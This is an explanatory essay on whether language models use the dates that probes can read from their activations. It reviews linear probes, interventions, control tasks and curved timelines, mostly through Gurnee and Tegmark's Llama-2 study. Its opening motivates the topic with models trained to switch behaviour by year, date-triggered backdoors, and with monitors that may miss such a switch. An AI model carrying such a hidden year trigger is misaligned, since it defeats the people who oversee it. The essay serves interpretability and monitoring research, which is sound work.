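# Do language models use the dates that can be read from their activations?

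## Encoding a date and using it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this it computes many intermediate numbers, from which a simple statistical tool can often recover a year, such as the year a sentence mentions or the year a historical figure died. Recovering the year doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on it, which takes a different sort of experiment to test. This matters because people can train a model to behave differently from one year to the next. Anyone who wants to predict or monitor that switch has to find the internal quantity that causes it, since a monitor that tracks some other quantity can give the year perfectly and still miss the switch.

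### From text to activations

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used the prompt "In 1960 there" in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). A sensible continuation is "was", because 1960 is in the past. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, splits four-digit numbers in two, so 1960 becomes "196" and "0".

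The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. One part of each layer, attention, gives the preceding tokens different weights and combines their vectors, so a word far back in the sentence can still affect the prediction (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). Another part transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their results to a running sum at that token, called the residual stream, and the next layer computes from the new sum. The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation. In Meta's Llama-2 models, an activation holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

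After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Here the final token is "there", which contains no year. For 1960 to affect the verb, attention has to move information about it from "196" and "0" to "there". The year can therefore be easy to find at its own tokens even if no information about it reaches the token where the model predicts the verb.

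An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector *w* in that space. Projecting the activation *h* onto the direction means multiplying *w* and *h* entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a single number, *w·h*. A linear probe for the year is a projection plus a constant, *w·h + b*. A researcher fits *w* and *b* so that the result is close to the known year on a set of examples. Other probes are small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns.

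In an intervention, the researcher changes activations while the model runs and observes the output, whereas probing leaves the model unchanged. Ablation removes a component or a direction, for instance by setting it to zero. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. For example, the researcher might replace the activations at the tokens of "1960" with those computed for "2060".

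### Which date?

Research on time in language models deals with at least three different dates, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The written year is the year that appears in the prompt. *The Other Mind* (2025) had models rate the similarity of two written years, over roughly 500,000 pairs, and fitted linear probes to predict several measures of the distance between them. The model receives the digits of a written year directly, so it would be surprising if its activations did not contain the year.

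The event year is the year associated with a person, a work or an occurrence. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names such as "Cleopatra" and titles such as "Stephen King's It" through Llama-2 and fitted probes for the year of death or release. They did the same with the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines. These prompts need not contain any digits, so the dates the probes recover must come largely from what the model learned in training. The choice of label also matters, because a person such as Cleopatra has both a year of birth and a year of death, and each needs its own probe.

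The current year is the year that the model's output treats as the present, and the prompt may not indicate it. Van Adrichem and colleagues infer it from verb tense. They vary the year in "In 1960 there" and find the first year for which present and future forms together are more likely than past forms. That year is 2024 for one version of OLMo2. They also ask models directly what year it is, which is a different measurement.

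One sentence can involve all three years. Suppose a prompt begins "In 1999 a library exhibited a manuscript by Dante Alighieri". The written year is 1999, the event year is 1321 if we go by Dante's death, and the current year is somewhere in the 2020s for a recent model. A researcher might be able to recover any of them at the last token of the name, depending on the labels used to fit the probe. It also matters which year an intervention changes. Patching "2060" over "1960" changes the written year. If the verb then changes from "was" to "will", the written year affects the tense, but the patch has not changed the current year that the model in effect compares it with.

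### Decodable and causally used

A date is decodable from an activation if a stated kind of probe can predict it on inputs that the probe did not train on. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes this formally. A researcher chooses a family of functions from activations to labels, selects one function using one dataset, and scores it on a separate dataset. Whether a date counts as decodable therefore depends on the family and the datasets. A year may be decodable by a small neural network but not by a linear probe, or for famous novels but not for obscure ones.

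Decodability is a statistical relation, so a date can be decodable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Tree rings, an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use that information. The same paper says that a system can have high mutual information with a variable (a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and still contain no state that represents it. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this about their own probes, writing that good predictions do not imply that the model uses what the probes find.

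A model causally uses a date if changing the date's representation, with all else fixed, changes the output as a different date would. If the intervention also scrambles the grammar of the sentence, any change in the verb might come from the grammar. If the model continues "In 1960 there" with nonsense after the intervention, the intervention has damaged something, but this doesn't show that the model uses the date, because a different date would not have produced nonsense.

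In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property, and she ties each to an experiment.

**Information.** The activations must carry information about the property. They pass this test if a probe's average error on unseen inputs stays below some threshold. The mutual information between the activation and the label is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is never smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a low error guarantees that the activation carries at least a certain amount of information.

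**Use.** The model must use that information to perform the task. To test this, Harding asks for an ablation that makes the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows which probe best resembles what the later layers do. The ablation should also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. The output must then get worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information that the subject is singular brings the two to 50% each, that is evidence of use. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" is not, because the verb still agrees with the singular subject. For "In 1960 there", the analogous result would be a model that gives "was" and "will" similar probabilities and otherwise writes normal English.

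**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the activation to encode the property incorrectly. Suppose a model places "Bohemian Rhapsody", a song from 1975, in the 1960s, and a probe on its activations also gives the 1960s. The researcher shifts the activation until the probe gives the 1970s, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the model's answer improves. If it does, the wrong date in the activation helps to explain the wrong answer. If it doesn't, the error probably arose elsewhere.

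No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property, and Harding presents the tests as ideals that real studies approach to different degrees. She also treats representation as relative to a task. For example, a model could use a year to choose a tense but ignore it when asked for the capital of France.

Philosophers disagree about the misrepresentation condition. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that statistical dependence alone gives no basis for calling a state mistaken, which is a reason to require more than information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its purposes. This disagreement matters little for dates. The correction experiment is worth running either way,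 since it is much easier to make a model worse by interfering with it than to repair a particular error.

### A model with two numbers

A toy model makes the difference between decodable and used exact. Let the whole activation consist of two numbers, *h = (t, f)*. The number *t* places the year on a continuous scale:

*t = (year − 2000) / 100*

The number *f* is +1 from 2024 on and −1 for every earlier year. The output is 3*f*, which we read as "is" when positive and "was" when negative.

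For 1990, the activation is (−0.1, −1) and the output is −3. Changing only *t* to 0.3, its value for 2030, leaves the output at −3. Changing only *f* to +1 makes the output +3.

A linear probe can recover every year exactly from *t* by computing 2000 + 100*t*, even for years it wasn't trained on, but the model never uses *t*. The model does use *f*, which is a rather poor predictor of the year. Over the years 1950 to 2050, the best guess from *f* alone is the midpoint of whichever period the switch indicates, 1986.5 or 2037. This explains about 59% of the variance in the year, compared with 100% for *t*. Choosing between the two numbers by probe score would therefore select *t*, the one the model doesn't use.

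The correction experiment works here too. If a fault in the earlier layers gives the year 2030 the activation (0.3, −1), the output is −3 and the model writes "was" instead of "is", even though a probe on *t* correctly reads 2030. Setting *f* to +1 fixes the error, but no change to *t* can.

A better probe would not settle which number the output depends on, because *t* and *f* rise together, with a correlation of about 0.77 over those 101 years. A probe that only has to tell whether a year falls before 2024 can take the sign of *f* or check whether *t* is below 0.24. Both rules classify every year correctly, however many unseen years the researcher adds to the test, but only one uses a number that the output depends on.

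With a narrower dataset, even the formula for the exact year is ambiguous. If all the examples come from 1990 and 2030, then 2000 + 100*t*, 2010 + 20*f* and 2005 + 50*t* + 10*f* all fit perfectly, and the choice between them depends on the fitting method. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With a very small penalty, it gives *f* a weight of about 19.2 and *t* about 3.8. The model's output is 3*f*, so it depends only on *f*, but *f* gets the larger weight only because *t* is measured in centuries. If *t* is measured in years, ridge regression gives *t* a weight of about 1 and *f* about 0.05, although the model's output is the same.

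Gurnee and Tegmark describe a realistic version of the problem that involves places. A model might have one feature for each country, marking whether a place lies in it, and nothing that represents latitude. A probe could still predict latitude well by weighting each country's feature by that country's latitude, but then the map would be in the probe, not the model. Features for decades or historical periods could produce a timeline in the same way. Control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself, help catch a probe that memorises its examples, but neither rule in the toy model memorises anything.

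Changing the prompt does not separate the two numbers either. Replacing 1990 with 2030 in the text changes both *t* and *f*, so the researcher cannot tell which of them flipped the output. Patching the whole activation has the same problem. The researcher has to change one number while holding the other fixed, which is easy in a model with two labelled numbers. A real activation has thousands of unlabelled ones, so the researcher must first find directions that correspond to *t* and *f*, and may be unable to change one without the other. Harding allows that when two properties are correlated in the training data and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents.

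## Reading a year from activations

Much of the debate about dates inside language models goes back to Gurnee and Tegmark's October 2023 probing study. They tested several ways a good prediction could mislead. Other researchers have since reanalysed the same data.

### Datasets and probe

One of the three time datasets contains 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, limited to the 350 most famous from each decade. Another contains 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and the last contains 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so the researchers put the creator's name in front, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". A probe trained on several Queen songs could then predict the date of another from the band's name alone, so they kept all works by one creator on the same side of the split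 between training and test sets.

For every name they saved the activation at its last token, in each layer. That is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name. Stacking the activations of *n* names gives a matrix *A* with *n* rows, and the known dates form a list *y*. Ridge regression then chooses the weights *w* that make

*‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²*

as small as possible. The first term is the total squared error on the training names, and the second is the penalty on large weights. The solution is

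*w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy*

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose λ, the researchers estimated how well the probe would predict each training example from all the others. With no penalty at all, a probe with thousands of weights could fit a lot of accidental patterns.

They scored the probes on the test names with R², which is one minus the ratio between the probe's squared error and the squared error of always guessing the average date. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. These are the results at 60% of the way through the layers, for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters:

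| Dataset | 7b, linear | 7b, nonlinear | 70b, linear | 70b, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, which had 256 hidden units, did barely better than the linear probe on the larger model and worse on the smaller one, probably because it overfitted. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, or at least that time is linearly decodable. The weaker claim is safer, because a linear probe can also read the year when the activations for different years lie along a curve.

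The scores rise smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, independently fitted probes to the same historical figures and got an R² of 0.78 for Llama-2-7B, close to the published value, and 0.70 for Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model. Before the first layer, where the vector at the last token contains nothing about the rest of the name, Llama-2-7B reached only 0.31, so most of what the probe recovers depends on the model combining the parts of a name and retrieving something about the person.

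The text around a name can also affect the score. Asking the model for a release date made little or no difference, which suggests that it retrieves the date even when not asked. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score surprisingly far, more than writing the name in capitals did. For headlines, the score improved when Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop and probed there instead of at the last word, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its closing punctuation. A low score can therefore mean that the probe was applied at the wrong token.

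### A timeline made of decades

Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about country features applies equally to decades. Under this membership hypothesis, the model stores only which decade a date belongs to, and the probe puts the decades in order.

Suppose a model represents the date of a song with three numbers, one for each decade. A song from the 1960s gives (1, 0, 0), one from the 1970s (0, 1, 0) and one from the 1980s (0, 0, 1). If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three numbers, the best linear probe is

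*year = 1964.5a + 1974.5b + 1984.5c*

A predictor that gives every song the midpoint of its decade is never wrong by more than four and a half years. If the songs are spread evenly over three decades, its R² is 0.89. Over seven decades, the span of the artworks dataset, its R² would be 0.98. A model that stores only decades could therefore easily reach the actual score of 0.885.

The order of the decades comes entirely from the dates the researcher supplied as labels, not from these three numbers. If the researcher swapped the labels of the 1960s and the 1980s, the probe would fit just as well, with two of its weights swapped.

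Leaving a whole decade out of the training data exposes this. If the probe trains only on songs from the 1960s and 1970s, *c* is always zero, and the ridge penalty keeps its weight at zero. With a very small penalty, the probe becomes 1969.5 − 5*a* + 5*b*. It predicts 1969.5, the average of the training data, for every song from the 1980s, which is 15 years too early on average. Leaving out the 1970s would reveal nothing, because the average of the other two decades, 1974.5, is also the average of the 1970s, so the test works best on periods far from the average date.

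Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on every century of historical figures, every decade of artworks and every year of headlines. They measured the result by proximity error: for each name, the share of all names whose predicted dates lie closer to its true date than its own prediction does. Random predictions give 0.5, and lower is better. They did the same with types of item, for example leaving out all the books or all the films, in case the model has one direction for the dates of books and an unrelated one for the dates of films. For Llama-2-70b the averages were:

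| Dataset | Period in training data | Period held out | Type in training data | Type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Artworks | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error is 0.119 when a period is left out, barely higher than when it is included. If each century had its own unrelated feature, the people of a missing century would all be dated near the average, and the error would be far larger. The simple membership hypothesis therefore fails for time. It fits places better, because leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164.

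The results for types are more mixed. The error for artworks rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the predictions were still in roughly the right order. This is probably because songs, films and books have different average dates in the dataset, so a probe trained without films can rank films correctly but date them all too early or too late. The pattern looks more like a shared direction with an offset for each type than like unrelated directions.

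As a further check, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights than before, which leaves much less room for memorising examples. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and kept only the leading directions. As they added directions, the rank correlation between predicted and true dates, which depends only on order, rose much faster than R². They infer that the order of events is present in the dozen or so strongest directions, and that the probe needs the rest to convert the model's scale into calendar years. However, the leading directions only show where activations vary a lot, and features for broad historical periods would also produce large variation.

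The authors acknowledge that a more complicated version of the membership hypothesis is still possible, in which a model has a hierarchy of features that don't follow the boundaries of decades or centuries. If the toy model is given a fourth number that is 1 for every song from 1970 on, a probe trained on the 1960s and 1970s gives some weight to it, and its prediction for the 1980s moves from 1969.5 to about 1971.2. One such feature helps only a little, but a few hundred overlapping ones, for wars, musical styles, technologies and forms of government, could let a probe predict years in a decade missing from its training data quite well, because that decade would share most of its features with its neighbours.

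The probe predicts dates less accurately when a wider range of them is left out of training. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with roughly equal numbers of people and left out each in turn. Over all the held-out predictions, R² was only 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B. For Llama-2-7B, the typical error was 97 to 133 years in the three middle periods, 337 years for people who died after 1814, and 509 years for those who died by 1150. As in the toy model, errors were larger for the first and last periods, where the probe has to extrapolate beyond the dates it was trained on.

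### How fine is the timeline?

Dates of death in the dataset span almost 2,800 years, so a probe can score well by getting the century right. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor given only each person's true century would reach an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within centuries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predictions and the true dates was only 0.12. He concludes that the model's advantage over simpler methods lies mostly in sorting people into the right century, and that a timeline should also order people within each century.

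The low figure is weaker evidence against a timeline than it seems. Only 0.4% of the variance in the dates lies within centuries. Suppose an activation contained the true year plus random noise of the same size throughout history. To bring R² down to 0.78, the noise would need a variance of about 0.28 times the variance of the dates. The expected correlation within a century would then be

*√(0.004 / (0.004 + 0.28)) ≈ 0.12*

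which is the value Barenholtz found. The same calculation for Pythia-2.8B, with its R² of 0.70, gives 0.10, and this too matches. Real errors vary in size between periods, so the close agreement may be partly luck. But a continuous timeline with this much noise would be about as bad at ordering people within a century as these models are, while features for centuries alone would give a correlation of zero. Better evidence would have to come from a model with smaller errors, or from datasets such as the artworks that cover a shorter span.

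### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the study soon after it appeared. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Texts about Dallas and texts about Austin both mention Texas, so a system that tracks which words occur together will give the two cities similar vectors, and a probe can turn that similarity into coordinates even if the system contains no map. Texts about people who lived at the same time also share vocabulary.

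Marcus makes two points, one about where the information comes from and one about whether the model uses it. The first is well supported. Sebastian Ruder, replying to the study in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, notes that much older models already encoded geographic relations and recommends them as baselines. Barenholtz ran such a comparison for dates, averaging static word vectors over each person's name. Static word vectors give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. The averages predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people who share a name, reached 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people.

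The signal also does not seem to depend on explicit dates. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found a chronological order in the vectors of texts from different years even after masking years, events and people's names. The paper calls this result preliminary and suggests changes in grammar as one alternative explanation.

A model could learn from word statistics alone that a composer lived in the eighteenth century and still use this to answer a question about her, so the source of the information doesn't settle whether the model uses it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed a way to test for use. The probe placed a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. If the model relies on the positions that the probe reads, its answers about distances from those cities should be wrong in the corresponding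 way. Davis is very confident that they are not.

The same test can be applied to dates. If a probe places a person two centuries too late, we can ask the model whether that person died before someone who lived in between. A wrong answer would suggest that the model uses the same direction as the probe, but wouldn't prove it, because both errors could have the same cause. For example, the model might confuse two people with the same name, which would make both the probe's reading and the answer wrong even if the answer didn't depend on that direction.

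Gurnee and Tegmark later claimed less than they had in the passage Marcus attacked. He quotes them as saying that language models learn "literal world models", but in the later abstract they wrote of "basic ingredients of a world model". They accept that representations of space and time are not a causal model of the world, and they conjecture that such a model is built on top of them. They still maintain that Llama-2 uses these features. Their evidence is that some individual neurons have weights similar to the probe's direction and respond to dates, and that changing the activity of a few of these neurons affects the model's predictions. This evidence differs in kind from a probe score and at least addresses the objection.

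### Curved timelines

A probe's formula is linear, but the activations it reads may lie on a curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, examined the written years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They isolated the part of the activations related to years with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The years formed a single curve, and their order along it almost exactly matched chronological order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99.

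The bend may be useful because a model's layers compute many weighted sums. If years lay on a straight line, every weighted sum would change steadily from the earliest year to the latest, so none could be high for the 1970s and low on either side. If each year is instead scaled to a number *x* between −1 and 1 and placed at the point (*x*, *x²*), a linear probe can still read the year exactly from the first coordinate. The second coordinate, with its sign reversed, is highest in the middle of the period. Modell and colleagues explain that extra bends let a linear readout compute more functions of the year.

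This may also help explain why probes extrapolate poorly. Among late years, *x* and *x²* rise together, so a probe trained only on those years may put part of its weight on *x²*. Because *x²* also rises toward the earliest years, the probe would then date those years too late.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such curves from the statistics of text. They start from the assumption that how often two years occur together depends only on the time between them, and that this association decays exponentially with the gap, as *exp(−|Δx|/σ)*. For word vectors learned from co-occurrence, they prove that the principal components are then waves along the timeline, alternating between sines and cosines. The *n*th wave has amplitude

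*aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))*

where *kₙ* is its frequency. Slow waves have large amplitudes and fast ones small amplitudes. Plotted together they form an open curve with ripples, which the researchers found both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model.

In this picture, a linear probe recovers the year by adding waves until they approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. The slowest wave gives a rough order, and each faster one makes the dates more precise. Karkada and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, the squared error with *r* components is roughly proportional to 1/*r*. This explains why Gurnee and Tegmark could recover the order of events with a few components in their reduced probes but needed many more for accurate years.

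*The Other Mind* found a further distortion in newer models when it probed Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on pairs of written years between 1525 and 2524. One of its measures of distance compresses years logarithmically as they recede from 2025 in either direction, so that 1600 and 1650 count as closer together than 1970 and 2020. Another is the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. In the Qwen models, the plain logarithmic distance became decodable in the early layers, while the distance relative to 2025 became decodable in the middle layers and peaked later. However, the researchers chose 2025 in advance. When they estimated the reference year from the models' similarity ratings, they got 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The probes are therefore better evidence that the models compress years further from the recent past than that they use any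 particular reference year.

A good regression score doesn't show whether the years lie along a straight line or a curve. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this more directly by averaging the activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 and computing the step from each year to the next, for five languages and three date formats. If the steps point in nearly the same direction, the years lie close to a straight line. Some prompts require more than one dimension. When a sentence gives both a starting day and a duration, *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) recovers a two-dimensional surface that reflects both.

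Curved representations also bear on the dispute over decades. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) returned to the artworks dataset with a probe whose target isn't fixed in advance. An ordinary probe uses a weighted sum of activations to predict the year. Modell's method finds a smooth function of the year that such a sum can predict, then another uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In Llama-2-7b, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself, which supports the original choice of target, but several other functions were also predictable. After Modell rotated the first five functions so that each was near zero for most years, they separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44.

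Rotating the axes doesn't change the space they span, so the same part of the activation can be described as a timeline with some waves added or as a set of features for decades. Both descriptions are accurate, and probe scores can't distinguish between them. The descriptions differ in whether later layers might read a projection that rises steadily with the year or one that responds to a particular decade, such as the 1970s.

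*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a later study that Gurnee worked on, reports something similar in how a model tracks the number of characters in a line. Ten features, each active over a limited range of counts, lie along one curve, and interpolating between the two or three active at a time closely reproduces the vectors for 150 different counts. This resembles Gurnee and Tegmark's guess that the model represents each date or place as a combination of the nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail.

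*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a study of weekdays, warns that a smooth curve fitted to activations may only connect separate states, with no meaning at the points between them. This matters more for years than for weekdays, because there are other years between 1970 and 1980 but no day between Monday and Tuesday. If a model stored only the two decades, a probe would read the midpoint of a curve drawn between them as 1975, even though later layers might make no use of that point.

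## What a high probe score does and does not show

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its score depends on what the probe learned as well as what the model learned. Researchers encountered this problem several years before anyone probed Llama-2 for dates, mostly while probing for grammar. The usual controls come from that research, and some are better suited to date probes than others are.

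### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Each word in their corpus has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, and the probe chose the right tag 97.2% of the time. However, most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe could score well by identifying the word and choosing the tag it usually had in the training examples.

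To measure how much a probe can achieve this way, they built a control task. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, choosing common tags more often than rare ones, and relabelled the whole corpus with these tags. If "walk" gets the tag "adjective", it keeps that tag everywhere, whether it is used as a noun or a verb. They then trained a new probe of the same kind to predict these tags from the same activations. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only get them right by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same procedure.

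| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Its advantage on the real tags may therefore come from memorising more words. Dropout, a popular way to prevent overfitting, lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy.

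Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The nonlinear probe got 92.3% and the linear probe 89.0%, but the nonlinear probe scored 93.0% on random rules, so its selectivity was negative. The extra 3.3 points could come from memorisation or from grammatical information that a linear probe cannot read. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may sometimes prefer the nonlinear probe for this reason.

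Selectivity also depends on the model, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the activations come from a model with random weights, even with the same probes. A difference in selectivity between two models may therefore mean only that words are easier to identify from one model's activations.

### Untrained networks

Another control is to keep the real labels but fit the probe to activations from an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If the score barely falls, the model's training contributed little to it.

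Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared probes on trained and untrained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. On part-of-speech tags, the best trained model beat an untrained one by only about 3 percentage points, 97% to 94%. On a harder set of 1,327 grammatical tags, the gap was about 8 points. The gap grew when they trained the probes on 1% of the labelled sentences. Accuracy on part-of-speech tags from the first layer of the untrained network then fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% that comes from giving each word its most common tag, while the best trained model still reached 94.8%.

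Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe identifies the neighbouring words from an untrained network's activations and memorises which tag goes with each combination of words. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from an activation. These probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one.

An untrained network still gives each token its own vector, which is random but the same every time the token occurs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so a probe can easily tell the tokens apart. Llama-2 is a transformer, a layered architecture in which each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the token's original vector stays in the sum. Attention with random weights also mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens.

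Tools more elaborate than linear probes have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe what each resulting direction responds to, and measured how well the descriptions predicted where the direction was active. The scores were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, particularly for the larger models.

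In a further condition, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and the scores fell to about chance. Untrained networks, however, scored well when each token kept the same vector throughout. Directions in these random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers, while directions in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to individual tokens. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the random layers merely preserve structure already in the text or add some of their own.

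### Reading a written year without training

The same effect can make a probe for written years look excellent on an untrained network. Take the years 1900 to 1999, which OLMo2 splits into a first token from "190" to "199" and a second from "0" to "9". As a simplification, suppose that the network's activation at the last digit is the sum of one random vector for the first token and another for the second. The year is also a sum of one number for each token, so 1973 is 1970 for "197" plus 3 for "3". A linear probe will read every year exactly if its weights map each of the twenty token vectors to its number, and such weights are easy to find when the activation has thousands of dimensions.

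Testing the probe on unseen years doesn't help if the researcher picks them at random. A probe trained on most of the hundred years has learned a value for "197" from other years in the 1970s and a value for "3" from years such as 1963, so it predicts 1973 correctly without having trained on it.

A control task doesn't help either. Suppose the researcher randomly permutes the labels of the hundred years, so that every "1963" is labelled, say, 1918, and tests the probe on the same years in new sentences. The probe can only add a value for the first token to a value for the second. Apart from the overall average, it has 18 free values to fit 99 independent differences between the years, so it explains on average 18/99, or about 18%, of the variance. With the real labels, it explains all of the variance. Selectivity, measured with R², is therefore high, at about 0.82, even though the network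 is untrained.

Leaving out the whole of the 1970s does expose the problem, because the probe never sees "197" and has no basis for giving it a value. Comparing the model with an untrained network also exposes it, because the probe scores just as well on both. Real random networks are more complicated than this sum, but any study of written years still needs an untrained baseline before it can use a probe score as evidence of what the model learned.

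### Shuffled years

Event years are different because a person's name usually contains no digits. The obvious control task is to shuffle the dates among the names, so that Cleopatra might be paired with Dante's year of death, and then refit the probe. We can calculate the result we should expect.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on *n* = 30,000 names, about four-fifths of the historical figures in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, using ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty. Each name's activation consists of *p* = 4,096 numbers. Suppose also that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that the dates are random and unrelated to the activations.

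The 30,000 dates, measured from their average, make up one point in a space of 30,000 dimensions. The probe's predictions are weighted sums of 4,096 columns of numbers, so they can only reach a 4,096-dimensional part of that space. A random point has on average a share *p/n* of its squared length in any such part, which gives

*training R² ≈ p/n = 4,096/30,000 ≈ 0.14*

The probe thus appears to explain 14% of the variance in dates that are pure noise. On new names its predictions still vary, but they have no relation to the dates. With Gaussian activations, the variance of these predictions is *p/(n − p − 1)*, or about 0.16, times the variance of the dates. This comes on top of the error from always guessing the average, so

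*test R² ≈ 1 − (1 + 0.16) = −0.16*

With 8,192 numbers per activation, as in the largest Llama-2 model, the two values are about 0.27 and −0.38. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty would shrink the weights almost to zero, and the test score would be close to zero too.

The published 0.785 for Llama-2-7b is well above any of these test scores, but every probe passes this control, however much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe's best possible score on their control task is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Most words in a corpus recur, so memorising them raises the test score. If each name occurs only once and the researcher splits the names between training and test, no test name occurs in the training data. The control score is then zero or lower, and subtracting it from the test score adds no information.

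Shuffling the years can still catch mistakes. If a person appears under the same name in both the training and test sets, with the same shuffled date, the probe will score above zero. Shuffling is therefore worth doing, but it checks the data more than the interpretation of the score.

### The words in a name

A more serious rival explanation is that the words in a name or title carry information about its date. One headline in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj". A probe trained on other headlines with "Socially Distanced" can date this one to 2020 even if the model has learned nothing about the pandemic. Names can also give clues about dates, since "Blanche of Castile" sounds more medieval than "Carl Sagan".

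A probe can learn to predict dates from the words in names, even when no name is in both the training and test sets, because different names share words. A simple baseline gives the regression only the words, with a 1 for each vocabulary word that the name contains and a 0 for every other. A probe on an untrained network's activations is a similar baseline that also accounts for word order and how the model splits words into tokens. If a probe on the trained model's activations scores much higher than both, the model's training must have supplied something that the probe could not learn from the words in its own training set.

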